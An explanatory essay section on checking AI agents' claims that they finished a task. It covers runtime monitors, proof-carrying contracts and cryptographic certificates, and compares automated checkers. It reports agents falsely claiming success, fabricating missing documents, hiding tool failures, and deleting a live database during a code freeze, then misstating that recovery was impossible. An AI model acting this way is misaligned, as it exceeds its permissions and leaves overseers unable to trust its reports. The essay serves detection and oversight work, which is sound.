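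This check would be needed even on a perfectly reliable network, which would remove only the problems with packets. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that calculated checksums for data traveling between gateways, the computers that connected its parts. Programmers assumed that this made the whole transmission reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped two neighboring bytes about once in every million bytes it copied inside its own memory, where no checksum protected the data. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, which their owners had to correct by comparing them with old printouts. At that rate, a test transfer of 100,000 bytes would have had about a 90% chance of passing.

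An agent's successful tool call resembles a delivery receipt. The ARPANET, a predecessor of the internet, sent a receipt whenever it delivered a message to a computer. These receipts were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving program had acted on the message. Saltzer and colleagues point out that only the receiving program can confirm this. When an agent reports that it has processed a refund, the confirmation comes from the sender of the request rather than the program that received it.

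Reading back the payment record checks a later stage of the refund than the return code does, but the shop can't see the last stage, the customer's bank account. It has to rely on the payment company's record or ask the customer. The file transfer is also easier to check because the original file shows exactly what the copy should contain, while the shop has no existing correct refund to compare with the new one.

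Checks on intermediate steps still save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives intact 37% of the time, and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time, so resending the whole file after every failure would be impractical. Similarly, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps correctly only about 60% of the time. Checking return codes along the way can stop it from building on a failed step, but the result still needs a check at the end.

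Careful record-keeping doesn't remove this need either. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon for running agents that logs each action before starting it, so after a crash it can reconstruct what the agent was doing. However, carrying out an action and recording its result are separate operations. If the crash comes between them, the log alone can't show whether the action took effect, and the outside service has to reconcile its records or allow a safe retry.

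### What a monitor can decide from a finite record

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the events of one run against a precisely stated property, either while the agent works or afterwards. The gates that Afoud and Wu built are runtime monitors, because each one tests one output of one run. A monitor's verdict applies only to the run it checked, and for some properties a monitor can't give a verdict.

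If an agent claims that it changed no other customer's account, a record of such a change proves the claim false, whatever happens next. Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that any violation becomes visible at a definite point. "The customer will be paid eventually" is a liveness property. No finite record can refute it, because money that hasn't arrived after a month could still arrive tomorrow. If the claim includes a deadline, a record showing no payment by then refutes it.

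| Claim | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed no other account during this task | Yes, at the first such change | Yes, once the task is over, if the record is complete |
| The agent will never refund more than the order total | Yes, at the first such refund | No |
| The customer will be paid eventually | No | Yes, when the payment arrives |
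| The customer will be paid within ten business days | Yes, after the tenth day | Yes, if the payment arrives in time |
| Every customer who is owed a refund will eventually get it | No | No |

No finite record can confirm or refute the last claim, because new customers keep coming and a late refund may still arrive. If the claim includes a ten-day deadline, one late refund refutes it, but no finite record can confirm it for all future customers. An operator should therefore ask for completion claims that have an end date. For example, a monitor can test "the refund will appear by 14 March" but not "the refund is on its way".

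To confirm that something didn't happen, the monitor also needs a complete record. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the example of an agent that manages investments. Its list of sent messages can show that it never disclosed the portfolio by email only if it includes every message that left the mailbox. They also warn that a query that times out doesn't show that no matching record exists. For the claim about other accounts, the database's log of changes is better evidence than the agent's list of tool calls, because one call can trigger changes that the agent never sees.

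Some claims are about more than one run. A monitor that records only one customer's refund can't show whether the agent would have treated another customer the same way. The operator would have to compare several runs, or run the agent again with only the customer's name changed.

If the monitor is meant to prevent a violation, it has to act before the violation occurs. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a case in which an agent runs cloud-computing jobs within a budget. Let b be the bill so far, r the highest rate at which it can grow, p the time until the monitor next looks, h the time needed to shut the jobs down, and B the budget. The monitor can safely wait only if

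b + r·(p + h) ≤ B

If an agent with a $1,000 budget spends $60 an hour, and its monitor checks the bill every 30 minutes and takes ten minutes to shut the agent down, the monitor has to step in once the bill exceeds $960. Waiting until the bill reached $1,000 would let the agent overspend during the shutdown.

### Proof-carrying code

A monitor has to watch every run, but a proof can cover all of them in advance. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied this idea to a computer that receives a program from somebody it has no reason to trust:

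1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may not write outside its own part of memory.
2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it follows the policy.
3. The recipient derives from the program the exact statement that the proof has to establish. A small checking program then verifies each step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the recipient runs the program and doesn't need to watch for the violations that the proof rules out.

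The recipient itself forms the statement to be proved, so the producer can't pass off a valid proof of something irrelevant. If somebody changes the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof establishes the statement about the changed program. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding it may have taken a lot of ingenuity. The recipient therefore has to trust the policy, the checker and the description of how the processor behaves, but not the producer.

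This division of labor suits language models. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. But the checker doesn't protect against a weak policy. If the policy only requires that a program never write outside its own memory, a program that calculates the wrong refund can still pass.

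### Contracts that require a proof for each action

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's tool calls. Two parties write a contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. The agent has to submit a proof with each tool call, and the Airlock performs the call only if the proof is valid.

Let v be what the agent can see, C the contract's constraints, and D the model of what a tool can do with the input i. The proof must show that for every state s and every state s′,

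if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′)

The call must respect the contract in every situation the agent can't rule out and for every effect the tool could have, including temporary ones. The tool's model must also allow at least one effect, because otherwise a call that the model doesn't describe would meet the condition trivially. Because the world can change while the agent prepares its proof, the proof must also remain valid after a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps.

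In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a language model that both parties chose in advance. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies. It requests a rating twice and receives a 5 both times. The agent then books a hotel with a rating of 8 for €900, which leaves €1,100 for everything else. Next, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock rejects the call. Neither the first booking call nor this one has a valid proof, so the Airlock can block both without detecting the conflict of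 interest or the attack.

The agent then claims completion by asking for the fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock blocks the payment. Once the records show three booked nights and a granted visa, the agent can prove it has reached the goal, and the Airlock releases the €300 without the family's approval. A proof can therefore support a completion claim if the agent submits it after the work and bases it on recorded results, though the proof is only as reliable as those records.

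Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. This depends on the checker and the Airlock's own programs working as described, and on several further assumptions:

- The tool models cover everything that the tools can do, including fees and changes that other people cause.
- The records remain true descriptions of the world.
- The constraints are sufficient for the protection that the parties want.
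- The agent has no way around the Airlock.

The Airlock enters each payment's limit in a ledger before it asks the payment provider to issue the payment. The contract keeps the ledger's total within €2,000, so the total charged also stays within €2,000 if the provider never charges more than a payment's limit. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, several outstanding payments could together exceed the budget. A proof about the Airlock can't establish that charges stay within their limits, because only the provider can ensure that.

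Similarly, the proof that the agent has reached the goal doesn't show that rooms are available to the family unless we assume that hotels honor their confirmations. A digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the booking service, but the hotel may still cancel the room.

The contract may also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Every call could then comply with the contract, and the trip would still be useless. They suggest using AI agents to search for such cases before the parties sign, but they haven't tested how well this works.

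The main guarantee prevents violations of the constraints but doesn't ensure progress. With a deadline in the contract, Ciliberto and colleagues can prove that either the payment or the cancellation procedure starts in time, but not that the agent completes the work. They have checked their theorems by computer but haven't measured whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly enough or finish useful tasks. An Airlock that rejected every call would never violate the constraints, so a fair trial would also have to count completed tasks.

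L3M takes a less demanding approach. Eisenach and colleagues prove facts about the software that restricts the agent, and list what each theorem leaves open. The agent itself doesn't prove anything about most of its individual actions. One theorem shows that a file tool can't name a path that leads out of the agent's folders. The theorem covers only the text of the path. A file inside those folders could be a link to somewhere else, so the software also has to check links while it runs. Another theorem shows that the agent's edits can be undone, assuming the storage system returns the same data it saved.

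### Cryptographic certificates

A proof for the Airlock has to be checked by a program that has the contract and the relevant records. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes short certificates that a recipient could check without repeating the agent's calculations and, in some versions, without seeing private data. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator writes the policy as a logical formula.
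2. A compiler turns the formula into equations between polynomials.
3. The agent, or a separate program, produces a cryptographic proof that it has data satisfying the equations.
4. The recipient checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

In the translation from logic to polynomials, zero stands for true and any positive number for false. The statement x = y becomes (x − y)², which is zero only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, the rule that the refund is $245 and the order number is 1001 becomes

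(refund − 245)² + (order − 1001)²

Both terms are at least zero, so the sum is zero only if both parts of the rule hold. A shop could use such a certificate to show a payment company that a refund follows its policy without revealing the customer's purchase history.

If the cryptography is secure, the certificate would guarantee, apart from a small chance of error, that suitable data exist. Gabbay emphasizes that it wouldn't show that the policy is sensible or the compiler free of bugs. It also wouldn't show that the data are true. If the policy allows returns within 30 days, an agent could satisfy the equations with an invented delivery date, unless the policy also requires something like the delivery company's signature on the date. In June 2026 the scheme was still a proposal, and Gabbay listed the resources needed to produce certificates among the things still to be measured.

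### The falling cost of proofs

For most of their history, proofs about software were too much work for ordinary projects. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 for each line of code.

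Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running software on many generated inputs. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, but a proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them.

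A typical proof shows that a small test program, which uses one of the libraries and runs on a RISC-V processor, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Ordinary testing would try only a sample of these inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

These proofs establish general security properties, whereas the one for seL4 shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, so they aren't directly comparable. A library could pass the new proofs and still return wrong answers. The proofs also cover only the test programs, so they may not apply to an application that uses a library differently. The project shows that proofs of general security properties are now practical for many libraries at once, but it doesn't measure how much work a proof like seL4's would take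 today.

The work could cover 123 libraries partly because a memory error is a mistake in almost any program, so nobody had to decide what each library was supposed to do. Proving that a library gives correct answers would require someone to write down what a correct answer is, which is the oracle problem again.

A precise specification can be valuable even before any code exists. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on a blockchain rule meant to ensure that accounts can pay their fees. The engineers started with only a design document and found the first bug while modeling the rule and trying to prove that it worked. Their proof was about the model, and a proof about a design can't show that the code matches it. They later closed that gap by separately proving that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model.

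### Which agent actions are precise enough to prove

The task of copying a file can be specified almost completely by requiring that the new file be identical to the original and that nothing else change. Limits on spending, lists of permitted recipients and restrictions on which folders an agent can use are also easy to state precisely. But they cover only part of the task, because an agent that stays within its budget and writes only to approved folders may still produce nothing useful.

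Many of these rules don't need a proof. A program can check whether $245 is more than the order total by comparing the two numbers. A proof is more useful when the rule covers more cases than a program can try. Suppose an agent writes a script to reformat every address in a customer database. The operator may want to know that the script never changes another field, whatever the addresses contain and whatever other programs are doing at the time. A test on a copy of the database can't cover all of these possibilities, but a proof can if its model of the database is accurate.

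The cost of the specification also matters. Suppose it costs $20,000 to write and review a formal returns policy. For a shop that processes a million refunds, this is two cents per refund. If a specification for a script that runs once cost the same, the damage that the proof might prevent would have to justify the whole $20,000. Cheaper proofs don't remove this cost, although AI can also help write specifications. Ciliberto and colleagues expect reusable templates to make specifications cheaper for common actions such as payments and bookings.

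Part of the returns policy may be impossible to formalize. The number of days since delivery is easy to calculate, but deciding whether the item is "in good condition" requires judgment. Fulfilling requests such as "resolve this customer's complaint" or "write a useful market report" mostly requires this kind of judgment. An operator can still prove some things about part of the task, such as that the agent offered no more than $50 in compensation.

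For the rest, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties name an expert, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its recorded answer as true. The travel agency's agent can then prove that a hotel was rated 8, but a misleading description may have produced that rating. If the rating model accepts one bad hotel in ten, those bookings will also have valid proofs.

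## How often completion claims are false

Every calculation about when to check depends on p, the chance that a completion claim is false. Reported incidents show what false claims look like in real use and whether a check could have caught them in time. But measuring p requires comparing many claims with the state the agent left behind.

### Incidents in real use

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was using Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Gupta reported that a command to create a folder failed, but the agent acted as though the folder existed and tried to move files into it. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name, so each new file replaces the last. The moves overwrote all but one of the files. Listing the folder would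 have revealed the error, but only before the first move.

In the same month, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the system was under a freeze that should have prevented any changes. A read-back would have come too late here as well, but a gate that blocked the agent from changing the live database would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive later announced an automatic separation between development and live databases.

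The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes a post in which he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Lemkin still had time to check this false report of failure by attempting the restoration. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes false completion claims by the coding agent Codex. In early tests, OpenAI gave it extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist, and it "would often falsely claim" to have finished. In the plainest cases, the diff (the list of changed lines) would have been empty, so anyone who looked at it would have caught the false claim. Codex works in a separate container, so users can check the diff before accepting any changes. After OpenAI trained the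 model to admit such problems, the share of artificial tasks of this kind in which it correctly said it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%.

A diff is less useful when the work is mostly reading. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a user who asked Claude Code to review 80 files. The agent reported that it had reviewed all 80, but it had opened only 11. Counting the files in the tool-call log would have revealed this before anyone relied on the review.

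### Shares of failures and shares of claims

Incidents can't provide a rate of false claims, because nobody counts the true ones. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* instead uses 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's state check.

Advani labeled the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for fixed phrases. A message counted as a false success if it contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission such as "I cannot". The search found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and another 361 messages had both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who read 200 of the clearly labeled runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the phrases don't identify which part of a message is false. An agent that truthfully reports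 a cancellation but has also charged the wrong card would probably count as a false success.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. Because these are shares of failures, finding p means adding the successful runs to the denominator. If all 8,146 of them ended in a completion claim, p is

616 / (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7%

The share of completion claims that are false is about 11% in the airline domain, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom. The true shares are somewhat higher if some successful runs ended without a claim, for example because the right response was to refuse.

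Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. Its agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so classifying their claims doesn't depend on how they word them. Among 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent wrote "success" in 75.8%. The two agent designs analyzed wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now very old, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

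Much newer models still make many false claims in some settings. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) controlled simulated robots on 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agent had to decide when it was done, because reaching the goal didn't end a run. A separate program judged success from the recorded movements, and the agent did not see the result.

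| Source and setting | Failures that ended in a completion claim | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline | 45% | about 11% |
| Advani, retail | 48% | about 12% |
| Advani, telecom | 3% | about 0.4% |
| Advani, AppWorld subset | 75.8% | about 71% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | 70.9% | 21.8% |

The share of failed runs that end in a completion claim can rise while the share of completion claims that are false falls. Bai and colleagues had Claude Code either choose one movement at a time or write short programs that combined several. With single movements, 38 of 90 runs failed, and 27 of those (71%) ended in a completion claim. With programs, 22 runs failed, and 19 of those (86%) ended in a claim. If every successful run also ended in a claim, the share of claims that were false fell from 34% to 22%, because fewer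 runs failed.

Claude Code made 70% of its false claims without taking a final look at the scene, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way. Bai and colleagues also tried telling the agent whenever a grasp or placement had failed. The share of failed runs that ended in a completion claim dropped from 14 of 16 (87.5%) to 13 of 16 (81.2%), a difference that could easily be chance.

### When a tool fails or is missing

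Some experiments make the task impossible and record what the agent reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with five kinds of obstacles. On average across the models, agents didn't report the problem in 62.5% of runs with a broken file reader, 76.4% of runs in which the file lacked the needed information, and 72.1% of runs without a download tool.

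In another group of tasks, the agent had to download and analyze a document that didn't exist. In 45% of these runs, it wrote the document itself and then analyzed it as though it were genuine. Checking only that a file with the right name exists would not catch this. The checker would have to look in the log for a successful download or compare the file with its supposed source.

Guo and colleagues call this behavior deception and report that agents often recognize the obstacle before substituting something else. The rates measure only how often agents left the problem out of their reports. Because the rates come only from tasks that the agent couldn't do as asked, they would be far too high as estimates of p for ordinary work.

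Agents are much less likely to make false claims when the system clearly signals a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The paper attributes the rate almost entirely to whether the tool's response declares the failure. When it does, agents report the failure honestly. False returns, like those Yang and colleagues found, are therefore especially dangerous.

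Instructions also help reduce false claims. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), human annotators read 3,600 responses that six models wrote after a failed tool call. The share of responses claiming a success the model hadn't observed fell from 22.8% at baseline to 9.3% under a transparency condition and 0.8% under an "evidence contract". Guo and colleagues found that a dedicated tool for reporting failures reduced unreported problems from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. An operator should therefore test such a fix on each kind of failure that matters.

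An agent can also claim to have done something it never attempted. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), models without any tools sometimes told users things like "I've set a reminder". When models had a memory tool, 10.4% of all responses said that a preference "has been saved" although the model hadn't called the tool. A program can easily catch this kind of false claim by checking whether the call was made.

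### What changes the rate

On tau2-bench, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani read the reasoning that the Qwen model writes out before it answers and found that the model often argued that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

When agents failed, they falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks. On AppWorld, they did so in 88% of failures at the lowest level of difficulty and 70% at the highest. Claims about easy tasks can still be more reliable, because agents may fail those tasks less often. If agents failed 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and claimed success whenever they succeeded, then at the AppWorld rates about 9% of claims about easy tasks would be false, compared with 41% for hard tasks. This result is therefore not a reason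 for operators to move their checks from hard tasks to easy ones.

The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can also inspect the system and act on it, whereas in airline and retail only the agent can make changes. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain of this kind and had just 15 false successes. If it is right, a customer's ability to check would help less with refunds, because customers expect them to be slow.

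Another study of the telecom tasks suggests that the setting matters even for the same model. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents to end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task. They found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point and inspecting the resulting state, and they had to remove extra formatting around the agents' tags before scoring them. At the 726 checkpoints where something had changed but work remained, GPT-6 Astra always named the right stage, so it never claimed completion too early. At the 135 checkpoints after the task was complete, it was right only 48% of the time, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. However, the same model made false completion claims in 71% of its failed robot runs.

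These false reports of unfinished work can also lead an agent to issue a refund twice or a person to waste time on a completed case. The models may have made this error because they took "completed" to mean that the customer had confirmed the solution. If so, the error is partly a disagreement about what the tag means, and a clearer definition might reduce it.

Older models had more trouble identifying the current stage in the middle of a task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at only 6% to 12% of mid-task checkpoints, although both did well before acting and after finishing. For the five models that were weakest mid-task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags were premature claims of completion. Most of the other wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already passed.

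A completion claim is riskier to trust when the agent has to hand over part of the task. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was unfinished both before and after these changes, but false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The researchers made both changes together, so we can't tell which mattered more. A shop therefore has reason to check claims closely when an agent passes a refund to the finance department.

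### Why one successful run says little

The same agent can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a support agent that says it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking, although the special requests field is still empty. To catch such cases, ThinkingBox checks the final state of the database and uses a model judge only for narrow questions about the reply. Its 507 tasks are split about evenly across five business domains, according to the accompanying paper, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026).

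Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65.36% of runs but passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks (25.25%). If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about one task in 5,000, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It never passed 45 tasks, and it succeeded in about 61% of runs on the remaining 334.

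A single average for p would therefore mislead an operator who handles several kinds of task. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since most of the tasks that GPT-5.4 completed at least once were ones it also sometimes failed. Even after 20 successes in 20 attempts, a task's failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Microsoft doesn't report how many failed runs ended in a completion claim, but its analysis of failures helps in choosing a check. On average across the models, 77.5% of failed runs contained a tool error or unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In 12.1%, a tool call succeeded but made the wrong change, which checking the return code wouldn't catch. Only 2.5% resembled the quiet-room case, in which the agent looks things up but never attempts the required change.

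### Estimating the rate for a deployed agent

Benchmarks can't supply the value of p for an agent in use, because their designers choose the tasks, simulate the customers and sometimes break the tools on purpose. An operator may give its agent easier work, but the operator's records may also be messier and its customers less predictable. Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. The tau2-bench runs come from models like GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and even GPT-5.4 is no longer close to the frontier.

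Measurements from real use are rarer. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five coding agents. A formula compared each description with the size and type of the actual changes and flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as badly mismatched, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Annotators sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand, and the most common type (45.4%) was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made.

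This 1.7% isn't comparable with the 22% to 26% in the robot tests, because a description can match the code even when the code doesn't work. In a sample of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labeled by hand, the formula found only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged weren't mismatches. Some of the flagged descriptions may belong to unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

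Their method is still a useful model for an operator. They divided the pull requests by agent, type of task and score before drawing a sample, had two people label it, and reported confidence intervals. A shop could do the same with its agent's completion claims. It should sample from all claims, not just those that led to complaints, and wait to label each one until its outcome is settled, which for a refund may take ten business days.

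Suppose the shop handles 9,000 simple refunds and 1,000 exchanges a month, and checks 300 claims of each kind against the payment and order records. If 6 refund claims are false, the estimated rate of false claims for refunds is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If 45 exchange claims are false, the estimated rate for exchanges is 15%, with an interval from about 11% to 20%. Weighted by volume, the overall rate is 3.3%. Pooling the 600 claims would give 8.5%, because exchanges are half of the sample but only a tenth of the tasks. The separate rates are more useful than either average because the shop can use them to decide to check exchanges more thoroughly.

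An operator who can't check hundreds of claims by hand might use an automatic checker and correct for its errors. If it catches a share d of false claims and wrongly flags a share f of true ones, then

p = (share of claims flagged − f) / (d − f)

If 7% of claims are flagged, d = 70% and f = 5%, then p is about 3.1%. But if f is 6%, p is about 1.6%. When false claims are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can double or halve the estimate, so the operator still needs many hand-checked true claims to measure f.

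The operator should also sample reports of failure, since the Replit agent was wrong about the backup and GPT-6 Astra often described finished work as unfinished. Changing the model, prompt or tool makes the old sample out of date, as it does with test results.

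## Experiments comparing automated checkers

Researchers measure a checker's false accepts and false alarms by testing it on agent runs whose outcomes people or a trusted program have already established. The results vary widely with the evidence the checker can read.

### Coded checks and screenshots

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office software and file managers. Each task comes with coded checks that read the application's data directly, for example by querying a browser's database or opening a saved document. For 120 of the tasks, people judged whether an agent had succeeded. The coded checks agreed with them on 113 tasks (94%), and a model judge agreed on 95 (79%).

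The judge used the same list of criteria and could look beyond the last screen. It chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, looked at their screenshots and could request more. But a serious mistake in a spreadsheet can be tiny on the screen. For instance, an agent might type two words into one cell instead of two neighboring cells. A program that reads the cells always distinguishes the two.

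The comparison favors code in one respect, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that programs couldn't fully check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes.

The coded checks had also been debugged. Before that, they agreed with people only 85.2% of the time, so their lead over the model judge was about 6 percentage points instead of 15. To find the bugs, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdict with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The program was wrong on 76 of these, and an automatic procedure then repaired 68. An operator could also use a model judge to find bugs in coded checks, by running both for a few weeks and investigating the disagreements.

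Judges that rely on screenshots can also reject completed work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs of phone agents. Some made this mistake because the change wasn't visible, such as the deletion of a database item, or because they relied too heavily on the final screenshot. Still, on five of the six benchmarks, a judge chosen for its results on the other benchmarks was between 85.7% and 92.1% accurate.

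### Judges that read transcripts

Judges did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani gave five models transcripts of the simulated customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. He measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful run. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The best score across all the models and five prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving it the full specification of the task didn't help.

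Advani attributes this to the agents' confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with phrases like "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agent's last message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's.

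The judges also scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of tool calls. This score is weaker evidence against them because the test compared false successes with failures the agent had reported honestly. The agent hadn't completed the task in either case, so a perfect judge of completion would have rated both groups the same and scored 0.5.

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. Advani trained a classifier on the words and word pairs that distinguish false successes from real ones. It scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training and took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge.

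These two percentages aren't directly comparable. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. The gap in AUROC is a better comparison of the two checkers because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

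At that setting, half of the runs the classifier flagged were real successes. If a shop checked 10,000 runs with the same mix, the classifier would flag 1,000, catching about 500 false successes and missing roughly 190 others. A flag is useful for deciding which runs a person or a read-back should examine first, but it would be a poor reason to reject a refund automatically.

The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, a simple version of it scored between 0.79 and 0.83. An operator would therefore need some runs with known outcomes before using it.

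Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do better on some tasks. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 1,019 recorded runs of computer-using agents. With a single call per run, each model agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. On the 284 hardest runs, agreement fell to 69.7% for Opus 4.8 and 67.3% for GPT-5.5. These results come from different tasks, so they don't show how the newer models would do on Advani's transcripts, but they suggest that a model with high average agreement can still do poorly on difficult cases.

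Judges can also be very accurate when the transcript contains the error and the prompt directs them to it. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a 14-billion-parameter model that had to check each step flagged every planted fault of four types and none of the 100 correct runs. These faults don't change the request or the final reply. When the same model saw only those two, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends testing a judge on pairs of runs that differ only in the fault, and subtracting its flag rate on the correct versions from its flag rate on the faulty ones.

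A judge that knows the required procedure can easily find a skipped eligibility check in a log. Many of the failures in Advani's runs were not planted, and to recognize one, a judge may have to work out what the final records should have been. This could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

### A fresh look at the same evidence

Sometimes the agent itself has seen the evidence that its claim is false. In one test, a browser agent had to log in to a website. After it submitted the user name and password, a "Logout" link appeared, and the agent correctly took this as a sign that the login had worked. But it then clicked the link, which logged it out. The page now showed a "Login" link, and the agent reported that this proved the login had succeeded.

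A program that looks for the "Logout" link on the final page would catch this error. The agent could see the relevant link both times, so it didn't need better access to the page.

Bai and colleagues found the same problem in their simulated robot tasks. They gave a separate judge only the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a new conversation, so the model could detect most of these failures but had missed them during the task.

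This is a good reason to separate the agent that does the work from the one that checks it, even if both use the same model. A new conversation doesn't contain the plan that the agent expected to succeed. But the judge also had to answer a direct question about the images, whereas the agents usually made their false claims without looking again. Requiring the original agent to look again and answer the same question might catch many of the same errors. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new conversation and how much came from the direct question.

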